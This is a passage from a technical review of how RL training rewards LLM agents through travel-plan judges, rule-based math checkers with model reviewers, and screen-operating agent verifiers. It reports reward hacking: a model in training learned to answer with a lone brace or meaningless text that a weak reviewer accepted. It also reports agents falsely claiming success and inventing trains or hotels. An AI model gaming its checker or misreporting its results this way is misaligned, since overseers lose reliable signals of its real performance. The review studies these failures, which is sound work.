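Ning and colleagues conclude that the turn-level verifier contributes more, which fits the human ratings and the results on hard requests. But on the real requests, removing the trajectory-level verifier lowered the score more. The agent without it scored 26.5 percent, no better than the untrained model, although annotators passed 66 percent of its itineraries and only 26 percent of the untrained model's. The annotators and the judge seem to have applied very different standards, unless the 26.5 percent figure is wrong.

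The paper gives one figure per variant and doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, though other results suggest the variation could be large. DeepTravel also replays failed requests, and without replay its method is close to plain GRPO. Yet the variant without replay scored 40.0 percent on the real requests, while GRPO scored 47.8 percent. Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, retrained DeepTravel on TravelPlanner, a public benchmark of 1,225 travel requests with programmed checks. Over four random seeds, the pass rate ranged from 32.5 to 50.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Differences of a few points in the table could therefore be chance, but the 15-point drop on hard requests without the turn-level verifier is more convincing.

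None of these experiments tests the gate. Removing a verifier changes which plans earn a reward, so a test of the gate would have to run both verifiers on every plan and reward the same plans as before. Ning and colleagues say that early rejection saves computation and makes training more efficient, but they did not measure the saving. They report about 30 hours of training per 100 steps, on 8 GPUs for the smaller model and 32 for the larger. They don't report how many plans the trajectory-level verifier rejected, how many turn checks this avoided, or how long training would take without the gate.

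As a hypothetical example, suppose that each attempt has three tool results, and that the judge needs one call to check each result and one to check the whole plan. Running both verifiers on everything would take four calls per attempt. If the trajectory-level verifier rejected half of the plans, the gate would lower the average to 2.5 calls, a saving of 37.5 percent. The coarse check uses the same large model as the fine check, so it saves only on the number of calls and the length of the input. The gate would have to reject a third of plans to match the number of calls made by the turn-level verifier alone. But the turn-level verifier could not do the job alone, because its rubrics don't cover whether the plan meets the traveller's needs.

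The paper also gives no false-pass or false-failure rate for either verifier, but the human ratings suggest that the judge is strict. It passed 63 percent of the larger agent's itineraries for real requests and, weighting the results by difficulty, about 50 percent for each synthetic set. The annotators' sample came from both sources, so the judge would probably have passed at most 63 percent of it, while the annotators passed 82 percent. If they were right, the judge rejected at least 19 of every 82 good itineraries, a false-failure rate of 23 percent or more. This estimate is loose because, with only 50 cases, the true share of good itineraries could be as low as 69 percent, which would put the minimum at about 9 percent. The annotators may also have been too lenient.

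There is better evidence that the agents became more truthful. In a separate user study of 50 real cases, annotators found factual errors, such as trains or hotels that don't exist, in up to half of the itineraries from the untrained and fine-tuned models. After reinforcement learning, the share was below 20 percent. The turn-level verifier targets misreported facts, but the study did not include an agent trained without it.

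### What a zero hides

A plan that gets the traveller to the Guangzhou fair half an hour late needs only an earlier flight, but it gets the same 0 as a plan that sends the traveller to the wrong city. If another attempt in the group passes, training makes both failed plans less likely, including the sensible hotel search in the late one.

DeepTravel drops groups in which the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.1 or less. With eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, a single pass gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so the filter removes only groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Requests that no attempt solved go into a buffer, and the agent tries them again after a fixed number of training steps, when it may have improved enough to solve them. Removing this replay lowered the smaller agent's pass rate on hard requests from 20.2 to 8.8 percent without constraints and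 from 21.4 to 8.8 percent with them.

Replay gives the agent another chance at a request but no information about how close the earlier attempts came. It also can't correct the judge's errors. If the judge misinterprets a request and rejects every good plan for it, the request keeps returning to the buffer.

The judge produces more information than the reward uses. Its six possible conclusions distinguish a late arrival from an incomplete answer, and its turn-by-turn verdicts show that only the hotel price was wrong in the second Guangzhou plan. A reward with partial credit could use both. But the gate saves calls by skipping the turn-by-turn check whenever a plan fails the trajectory-level verifier, and that check could have shown which parts of the failed plan were sound.

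Two studies on TravelPlanner measured how much partial credit helps, with quite different results. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with programmed checks, running the training five times for each reward. Every reward gave 0 to a plan in the wrong format. The most generous one gave a correctly formatted plan credit for the share of constraints it met, plus a bonus for meeting all the constraints of one kind and a further bonus for meeting all of them. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a pass rate of 39.9 percent with this reward, but all five of its training runs collapsed when only fully valid plans were rewarded. The larger model averaged above 42 percent with either reward.

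Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, where they trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Rewarding only full success gave pass rates of 33.8, 46.6 and 60.9 percent, while the best reward for each size gave 34.9, 49.9 and 62.8 percent. The best reward for the two smaller models began with partial credit and later switched to full success only. The best reward for the largest model gave partial credit throughout.

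The models' starting success rates probably explain much of the contrast. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned their three models on 1,198 successful trajectories, after which the models solved 6.9, 12.2 and 19.7 percent of test requests. If all requests were equally hard, eight attempts by the smallest model would include at least one success 44 percent of the time, and eight by the largest would 83 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model started at zero, so a reward for full success gave it almost nothing to learn from. But their larger model started at only 0.6 percent and still learned from the same reward, so the starting rate isn't the whole explanation.

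DeepTravel's smaller agent is closer to the models that Wu and colleagues trained. After fine-tuning, it already passed 40 percent of real requests and about 12 percent of hard synthetic ones. All-or-nothing rewards probably hurt it little on ordinary requests and more on hard ones, where replay also made the biggest difference.

### Later travel planners

Several later systems keep a reject-early gate but use it only for format. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) computes its plan reward by multiplying a format score of 0 or 1 by the sum of a common-sense score and a user-preference score. A badly formatted plan therefore gets zero for this part of the reward, while a readable plan with a flaw can still earn partial credit. The benchmark *VeriTrip* (2026) likewise stops if a program can't parse the itinerary, and otherwise checks each fact and reports the percentage that are correct. A format check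 takes almost no computation and seldom rejects a plan that the later checks could have scored, so these gates avoid most of the false failures that a model judge can cause. They also save less computation, because a readable plan with an impossible schedule still goes through the full evaluation.

*Behavior2Trip* does keep a rule about every turn, which gives the whole attempt a penalty of 1 if any tool call returns an error message. A program can detect error messages reliably, so this rule doesn't accumulate a judge's mistakes as DeepTravel's does. But like DeepTravel's, it penalizes an agent that makes a bad call and then corrects it.

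Other researchers disagree about how to score plans of similar quality. *TripScore* (2025) uses a finer, expert-validated score to distinguish between nearly feasible plans, because a small edit can make a valid itinerary invalid. *ArenaRL* (2026) argues that scoring each attempt separately is too noisy for open-ended tasks, and instead has a judge compare attempts in a tournament. A ranking can distinguish the late arrival in Guangzhou from the trip to the wrong city even when neither is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the best plan is valid. An absolute check such as DeepTravel's is meant to do that.

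The most direct criticism of DeepTravel comes from Bui and colleagues, who argue that an agent that writes an itinerary from start to finish loses track of limits such as the total budget. On five-day trips, their sequential baseline stayed within budget 98 percent of the time on the first day and 42 percent on the fifth. Their system plans the days in parallel, and before a booking enters the plan, a program rejects it if it would exceed the budget. This system reached a pass rate of 52.7 percent on TravelPlanner, compared with 44.0 percent for their version of DeepTravel. The comparison changed the planning method and did not test the order of the verifiers, but it suggests that checking a simple constraint with little compute can be more useful during planning, when the agent can still choose another hotel, than after the itinerary is finished.

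Another limit, which *GroupTravelBench* (2026) points out, is that DeepTravel and similar systems plan for a single user. When several people travel together, the agent has to learn what each person wants and settle conflicts between them. A coarse check that compares the itinerary with one person's written request could then pass a plan that suits only that person.

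## Mathematical answers: a rule-based check with a model as second opinion

Unlike travel requests, the math problems used in training usually have an answer key. A program can compare a model's final answer with the key almost instantly, and a match nearly always means the answer is right. A mismatch is weaker evidence of an error, because a correct answer may be written differently from the key. Several research groups therefore run the program first and let a language model review the answers it rejects. This is an appeal gate, the reverse of DeepTravel's arrangement. Both checks examine only the final answer, not the solution's steps, so the second check is "fine" only in that it judges the answer more flexibly.

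### How the rules compare two answers

The model is prompted to put its final answer in a box, using a formatting command that the program can find. The program takes the contents of the last box, removes some of the formatting and compares the result with the key. The simplest checkers compare only text. Others also read both answers as numbers, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. A text comparison rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3, while a numerical one accepts it.

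*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is harder for a program. A problem states that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and asks for β. The key is π/4. The model answered 45°, the same angle in degrees, and the checker marked it wrong. A programmer could add a rule that converts degrees to radians, but the next mismatch may involve hours and minutes, or a formula written out in full where the key uses a symbol. A small DeepSeek reasoning model, given only the two answers, converted 45° to π/4 and accepted the answer.

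### How many correct answers the rules reject

To measure such errors, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets and collected two answers to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample. The table shows the percentage of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct answers that each of three common checkers accepted. The last column comes from a separate set of general science questions.

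| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

This percentage is the checker's *recall*, or 100 percent minus its false-failure rate. On the math sets, the VERL checker, which mostly compares text, has an average recall of 86 percent, so it fails an average of 14 percent of correct answers. The other two checkers average 92 and 93 percent. Huang and colleagues report 86 percent as the average for rule-based checkers, but that figure matches only VERL's math average. About 99 percent or more of the answers that each checker accepted on the math sets were correct.

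The checker's recall was lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models solve, which tend to have complicated answers. The false-failure rate can therefore rise as the model improves during training, even if the checker stays the same.

The audit mentioned earlier, which found that 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, comes from *TinyV* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025). (This is a different group from the one that studied one-sided verifiability.) They counted a rejected answer as correct only if two large language models both accepted it. They reviewed 200 of these answers by hand and found one mistake.

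The 38.5 percent is the share of *rejections* that were wrong, which is much higher than the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. Xu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, or roughly a million answers. If the answers outside the audit were all correct and the checker accepted them, it rejected about 87,000 of 860,000 correct answers, or 10 percent. The true figure is somewhat higher if many answers were not boxed, because the audit left those out. The 10 percent estimate is close to what Huang and colleagues measured.

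The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer, as when the key is "any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd". Formatting was second, and differences in notation, such as (−∞, −5) versus k < −5, were third. Some of the pairs that Xu and colleagues list as equivalent are debatable. They accept 85.71 when the key is 600/7, and 1.3 percent when the key is 1.27 percent. Whether accepting a rounded answer corrects a false failure or creates a false pass depends on how exact an answer the question requires.

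False failures also affect which problems a model can learn from. Early in a training run with groups of eight attempts, the rules marked all eight attempts wrong in about 50 percent of groups, while the language models did so in 35 percent. About 15 percent of groups therefore contained at least one correct answer but produced no update.

### Training with a second opinion

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, with Math-Verify as the first check and a small language model reviewing its rejections. They tried three reviewers, each with 1.5 billion parameters. The first was a general DeepSeek reasoning model, not specially trained to check answers. The second, general-verifier, is a public model trained for that task. The third was the same DeepSeek model after they had fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of checking.

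The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint from each run. The two math columns are averages over six benchmarks, and the science column is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then general DeepSeek model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
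| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The general DeepSeek model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by about a quarter. It was a mediocre reviewer of the DeepScaleR answers that the rules had rejected. It accepted half of the correct ones, and 30 percent of the rejected answers it accepted were wrong. This weakness would not have shown in a test on all answers, because 98 percent of the answers it accepted there were correct.

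Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model a better reviewer on a fixed test set. Averaged over the four math sets, it recovered 62 percent of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49 percent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the fine-tuned model was the worst of the three in training. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model in training had begun to answer with a single opening brace, "{", or with long stretches of meaningless text, and the reviewer accepted these as correct. Accuracy then collapsed. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, before the collapse.

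An opening brace matches no answer key, so the rules would have rejected it every time. A reject-early gate with the same two checks would have given it 0 without sending it to the reviewer.

Huang and colleagues also tested reviewers directly by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The fine-tuned reviewer accepted empty symbols, such as a brace, 29.5 percent of the time. The general DeepSeek model accepted them 23.6 percent of the time, although no model had exploited this weakness in training. Huang and colleagues suspect the model they trained was too weak to discover it, in which case a stronger one might. Large general models were harder to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols only 0.4 percent of the time, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in math accepted them 18.9 percent of the time.

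The small reviewers that were hardest to fool were two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning. Empty symbols fooled each of them 0.2 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. In a training run with the larger version as reviewer, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. The trained model scored 21.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for high-school students, compared with 15.3 percent for the model trained on the rules alone. This was only one run, but it suggests that a weak reviewer caused the collapse and that appeal gates don't inevitably fail this way.

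### TinyV

Xu and colleagues built TinyV to review a rule-based checker's rejections. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that receives the question, the key and the model's answer, and replies "True" or "False". Half of its 159,000 training examples were correct answers and half were incorrect. Some of the examples were real rejections from the audit, and others were correct answers that a larger model had rewritten to look different from the key.

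TinyV added only 6 percent to training time, because it writes one word and runs only on answers the rule-based check rejects. A version that wrote an analysis before its verdict trained models about equally well, but the run took 54 hours instead of 19.

Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 problems known to produce false failures, once with the rules alone and once with TinyV as reviewer:

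| Model and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules then TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules then TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

The largest gain, 10 points, is on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues assembled from 250 problems on which the rules had rejected a correct answer. A language model graded this benchmark, so the gain does not come only from how the rules score answers. But a reviewer should help most on problems like these. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 problems, so the differences there amount to one problem for the first model and four for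 the second.

Scores on the three standard benchmarks may also understate TinyV's effect, because Xu and colleagues graded the answers with the same rule-based checker whose errors TinyV was meant to correct. A model that has learned that an answer can be written in several acceptable ways could lose points for using them.

### The appeals experiment

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed the method described earlier that sends about a tenth of the rules' rejections to a small verifier. That verifier is TinyV. They trained four models with four kinds of reward:

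- "Rule" uses the rule-based verdict alone.
- "LLM-as-Judge" uses a language model's verdict alone.
- "Appeals" uses the rules and lets TinyV overturn some of their rejections.
- "Appeals+PGFC" also estimates the rules' false-failure rate from TinyV's reversals and adjusts each training update accordingly.

The table gives average accuracy over six math benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule | LLM-as-Judge | Appeals | Appeals+PGFC |
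|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Replacing the rules with a judge gave the worst result for every model and left Llama less accurate than before training. Appeals on their own did worse than the rules for three of the four models. Cai and colleagues tested a much weaker form of the gate than Huang and colleagues or Xu and colleagues, which may explain why they didn't find the gains those two papers report. In the run with the smallest Qwen model, TinyV reviewed 8 percent of all attempts and overturned the rules' verdict on 23 percent of those. This changed the reward for fewer than 2 in 100 attempts, so it could hardly have recovered many correct answers. The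 lower scores may reflect variation between runs, or harm from the overturned verdicts.

The same figures raise doubts about TinyV's accuracy. If the appeals were a random tenth of the rejections, as the method specifies, the rules rejected about 81 percent of attempts. If TinyV was right to overturn 23 percent of the rejections it reviewed, the rules rejected almost half of all correct answers, far more than the 7 to 14 percent that Huang and colleagues measured on math problems. If the rules rejected only 10 percent of correct answers, TinyV must have accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers it reviewed. Cai and colleagues don't report how many of the reversals were correct, so either explanation is possible.

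Appeals+PGFC gave the highest average for every model, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the rules alone. Unlike the other settings, it also compares each attempt with a fixed value based on the estimated false-failure rate instead of the group's average, so groups in which every attempt failed still change the model. The paper doesn't include a run with the same fixed value and no appeals, which would show how much of the gain comes from this change. When each model had eight tries at a problem, Appeals+PGFC beat the rules alone for only two of the four models.

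### Would stopping at the rules have cost more?

To compare the arrangements using the same two checks, suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 400 are correct. The rules reject 10 percent of correct answers and every wrong one. The reviewer accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, and these rates stay the same whichever answers it is given.

| Arrangement | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reviewer calls |
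|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject-early gate | 324 | 0 | 360 |
| Appeal gate | 396 | 30 | 640 |

The reject-early gate is worse than the rules alone. It sends 360 answers to the reviewer, all of them correct, and the reviewer rejects 36. The appeal gate recovers 36 correct answers but accepts 30 wrong ones, because its false-pass rate is now essentially the same as the reviewer's.

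The balance depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. If only 100 of the 1,000 attempts were correct, the appeal gate would recover 9 correct answers and accept 45 wrong ones. If 800 were correct, it would recover 72 and accept 10. Recovered answers are especially valuable early in training, because they can provide a success in groups that would otherwise have none, but most of the answers that reach the reviewer at that stage are wrong.

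In experiments by Huang and colleagues, having a model check the answers that the rules rejected raised accuracy when the model remained reliable, by about 2 points on math and 3.6 on science, where the rules missed half of the correct answers. When the model could be fooled, using it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on Skywork-OR1 and 5.5 on science, compared with using the rules alone. The extra computation matters less than these differences in accuracy, since it added 6 to 26 percent to training time in the two studies that measured it.

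For math problems with short answers and a good rule-based checker, relying on the rules alone is therefore a fairly small mistake, and safer than using an untested reviewer. Relying on them is harder to justify when answers are so varied that the rules reject half of the correct ones. All of these results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may be better at finding a reviewer's weaknesses.

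### Repairing the rules first

Developers can also reduce false failures by improving the rule-based checker. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) examines which kinds of answer current checkers get wrong. Earlier audits needed a person or a model to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin instead rewrote answers from the answer key in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction differently, so any rejection is certain to be a false failure. Xin also made changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number. If the checker accepts one of these altered answers, that is a false pass.

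Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Each checker was scored only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle:

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text comparison from the DeepSeek-Math line | 95.2% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
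| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the pairs, so a benchmark score can depend on a setting that papers seldom report. The ranking of the checkers is less certain. Xin writes that it stays the same without the synthetic answers, but the first two checkers then swap places, at 87.8 and 88.3 percent.

Trivial differences in spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting, which could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop at the end. The share in training may be different, because Xin tested every kind of change whether or not models often produce it. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary language was the main problem in real answers. For example, a program may fail to match "odd" with "any odd number of participants", and removing stray punctuation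 won't fix that.

The checker that compares text, then numbers, then algebra made a different kind of error. It accepted every equivalent answer it could process, but crashed or timed out on the other 12.7 percent. A developer could treat these cases as unclear and send only those to a reviewer, which would turn the appeal gate into a two-way gate and save many calls. But this might not keep out worthless answers, because the checker would probably fail to process an opening brace too.

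The same checker also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they are within 0.01 percent of each other, so it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. Xin found that the checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one it processed when the key was 10,000 or higher. An appeal gate can't correct these wrong acceptances.

Better rules also make a reviewer less useful. If cleaning up the text lowered the rules' false-failure rate in the invented example from 10 to 3 percent, the rules would wrongly reject only 12 correct answers. The reviewer would recover about 11 of them and still accept 30 wrong answers.

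## Screen-operating agents: looking further only when the last screenshot is unclear

An agent that operates a phone, browser or desktop looks at a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and then looks at the next screenshot. Its result may be a saved file, a changed setting or a placed order, which the screen may not show. A judge that reviews the screenshots afterwards can therefore miss the result, whereas a checker can read a math answer directly on the page.

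*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Ubuntu desktop. A user asked an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opened the notification panel, found the switch and clicked at its position, but the panel closed and the desktop reappeared. The agent reported success. Its screenshots didn't show whether the click had worked, and the switch was in fact still off.

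Benchmarks usually handle this with a hand-written script for each task that inspects the machine's files and settings, but the scripts can be wrong too. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, two annotators reviewed the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts had marked as failures. They agreed that 34 were successes, so the scripts had rejected about 14 percent of the successful attempts. One script accepted several file names for a photo of Mount Hua, but not "Mount Huashan.jpg".

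### A verifier that can use the machine

VAGEN, the verifier that Cui and colleagues built, is also an agent. It can operate the machine after the first agent has finished, but it is instructed to start with evidence that takes less work to gather. Before VAGEN starts, a language model summarizes the first agent's attempt in one sentence per step. The summary keeps what was on the screen and what the agent did, but leaves out its plans and reasoning, which may contain false claims.

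1. **Final screenshot and summary.** The verifier reads the request, the summary and the last screenshot, without using any tools. If these clearly show success or failure, it gives its verdict and stops.
2. **Earlier screenshots.** If the last screenshot is ambiguous, the verifier uses the summary to choose earlier steps and looks at their screenshots.
3. **Interaction.** If the recorded images don't settle the matter, the verifier uses the mouse and keyboard, shell commands or Python code to inspect the machine. On phones it has only the touchscreen controls.

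This is a two-way gate used twice, so a wrong verdict that looks clear at the first stage is final.

In the Do Not Disturb case, the verifier could not tell from the screenshots before and after the click whether the mode was on. It took a new screenshot, which showed a notification about software updates, a sign that the mode might be off. It opened the wrong menu, then found the notification panel, where the switch was grey. It ran several shell commands to confirm that the mode was off and reported a failure with high confidence.

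The gate depends on how well the model follows its prompt. One version of the prompt describes the stages as a suggested strategy and ends with an instruction to start from the key screenshots, which encourages the model to skip the first stage. A revised version forbids tool use in the first stage and instructs the model to stop once the evidence is sufficient.

### What the extra stages catch and cost

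Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the verifier. It correctly judged 92.9 percent of the attempts by Claude and 93.4 percent of those by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. A judge that used the same model but read only the action history and the last 15 screenshots was correct on 84.7 and 85.3 percent. On Claude's attempts, these results imply that VAGEN accepted about 12 percent of the failures and rejected 5 percent of the successes, roughly half the other judge's error rates. The reference labels are the script verdicts as corrected by the annotators, who reviewed only attempts that the scripts had rejected. Any failed attempt that a script accepted therefore still counts as a success.

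The next table shows results on Claude's attempts for versions of VAGEN and for ZeroGUI, an earlier judge that uses only recorded screenshots. Accuracy is lower here because the labels come from the uncorrected scripts.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | Steps | Screenshots | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 77.2 | – | 14.1 | 832 |
| VAGEN | 83.1 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 1,218 |
| VAGEN without the staged instructions | 80.8 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 1,137 |
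| VAGEN without interaction | 78.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 532 |

Most of VAGEN's advantage comes from interacting with the machine. Without that, it is about as accurate as ZeroGUI but needs fewer than half as many screenshots, because it chooses which ones to look at. The staged instructions improve accuracy by 2.3 points but save little. They reduce screenshots by 11 percent and slightly increase steps, although they reduce steps by 12 percent on the weaker agent's attempts.

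The paper reports the number of tool calls but not the share of cases settled at each stage, which can only be roughly estimated from the step counts. A case settled at the first stage takes one step and the limit is 30, so for the average to be 17.4 steps, more than half of the cases must have gone past the first stage. The verifier ran 1,070 shell commands and used the mouse and keyboard even more often, so it probably used the most resource-intensive stage routinely.

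Claude needed an average of 28.5 steps to attempt a task, so checking an attempt took about 60 percent as many steps as making it. Checking may also use more computation than the table shows, because the table doesn't count input tokens. At each step the model can have up to ten screenshots in its context, and rereading old ones still uses computation.

A verifier that interacts with the computer can also change the evidence, for example by closing an unsaved document or deleting a file. Cui and colleagues recommend running the verifier in a sandbox and, where possible, restricting it to read-only actions.

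### Training a judge to stop or probe

VAGEN relies on a prompted model to decide when it has enough evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make this decision. They also found that VAGEN's advantage depends on the model it uses. With Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, VAGEN's verdicts matched the scripts' on 65 percent of OSWorld attempts, while ZeroGUI's matched on 72 percent.

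The system's judge reads the request, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five criteria and marks each one as met, violated or uncertain. The agent fails if any criterion is violated and succeeds if all are met. If some criteria are uncertain and none are violated, the judge sends the uncertain ones to a probe, a separate screen-operating model that can take up to 15 steps to find the evidence. The judge can use the probe twice.

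Good criteria can greatly shorten the probe's search. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. A prompted GPT-5.4 produced a criterion that required comparing all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge's criterion required looking for a slide without notes, and finding one was enough to establish failure. In another case, the probe found a setting in two steps when the judge's criterion named the menu that contained it. With a criterion that gave no location, the probe failed to find the setting in nine steps.

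Wang and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate about 1,270 evaluations by the larger model Kimi K2.6 that had ended in the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, with this reward:

| Judge's verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The rewards in the table determine how sure the judge should be before it stops. If its verdict from the screenshots is right with probability q, its average reward for stopping is 1.7q − 0.7. If probing would raise that probability to r and always leads to a verdict, the average reward for probing is r − 0.3. Probing is worthwhile only when r is greater than 1.7q − 0.4. If a probe would raise the probability to 90 percent, the judge should probe only if it is less than about 76 percent sure. Above 82 percent, it should stop even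 if the probe would make the verdict certain. Training on this reward teaches the judge to accept a substantial risk of error in exchange for fewer probes.

Group-relative training would compare several evaluations of the same finished attempt. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't possible, because probing the machine changes its final state and repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state. Their method evaluates each attempt once and compares that evaluation's reward with the average for a batch of different attempts.

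Training a 4-billion-parameter judge raised its agreement with the scripts on OSWorld from 73.7 to 82.0 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4 without this training (81.9 percent). Across desktop, mobile and web tasks, the trained judge averaged 74.1 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. The trained judge also used 48 to 60 percent fewer probe tokens. Its agreement on web tasks was only 62.8 percent.

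### How often the trained judge probes, and what it misses

Wang and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts as the reward for training a screen-operating agent. During this training, the judge used the probe in 4.3 percent of evaluations, down from 5.7 percent before training. The share of missed successes fell from 10.0 to 4.6 percent, and agreement with the scripts rose from 77.8 to 81.4 percent.

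The remaining errors are mostly false passes. The judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6 percent of attempts. Missed successes account for at most 4.6 points and unresolved cases for 0.4, so at least 13.6 percent of attempts were rewarded although the scripts had failed them. For the untrained judge, the same calculation gives at least 10.3 percent. Training clearly made the judge better at recognising successes, but these figures don't show that it rewarded fewer failed attempts. The scripts may be wrong in some of the disagreements, as in the Mount Hua case.

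The judge may also have probed too rarely. On the OSWorld test attempts, forbidding the probe lowered agreement from 82.0 to 74.1 percent. The probe can change a result only when the judge uses it, so the judge must have used it in at least about 8 percent of those evaluations, ignoring random variation between runs. That is nearly twice the rate during the agent's training, though the tasks and agents were different.

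Rewards from the trained judge improved the agent modestly. Wang and colleagues measured Pass@4, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in four tries, and it rose from 43.93 to 47.14 percent, or from 123 to 132 of 280 tasks. On the 74 tasks that involved several applications, which the agent had not trained on, the number solved rose from 13 to 17. Rewards from the untrained judge raised the overall total to 128 tasks, and rewards from ZeroGUI raised it to 127. The trained judge's lead of four or five tasks could be due to chance.

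### A slower verifier with the same name

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, describes a different system with the same name. Instead of training a judge, it prompts an existing model to investigate every attempt. The model first explores the application, for example to find out where a notes app stores its files. It then writes the criteria and checks them through the screen or with code.

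Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. The verifier can use the agent's claim of success to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement is met. When the machine is available, one finding from a lasting source, such as a saved file, is enough to confirm a requirement. Refuting it takes two separate findings. If the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the requirement, the verifier abstains.

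The table compares this verifier with a single call to the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The accuracy and false-pass figures count abstentions as failures.

| Environment | Accuracy, one call (%) | Accuracy, full investigation (%) | False-pass rate, one call (%) | False-pass rate, full investigation (%) | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4 | 90.5 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 18 |
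| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4 | 79.5 | 27.9 | 13.9 | 22 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6 | 86.4 | 24.8 | 5.4 | 30 |

Full investigation at least halves the false-pass rate, but on most of these tasks it leaves between a fifth and a third of attempts undecided. If a developer treats those as failures, some good attempts get no reward. On OSWorld, full investigation recognised 71 percent of the successes, compared with 75 percent for the single call. The verifier was 89 to 95 percent accurate on the attempts it did decide, so leaving the undecided ones out of training may be better than giving them zero reward.

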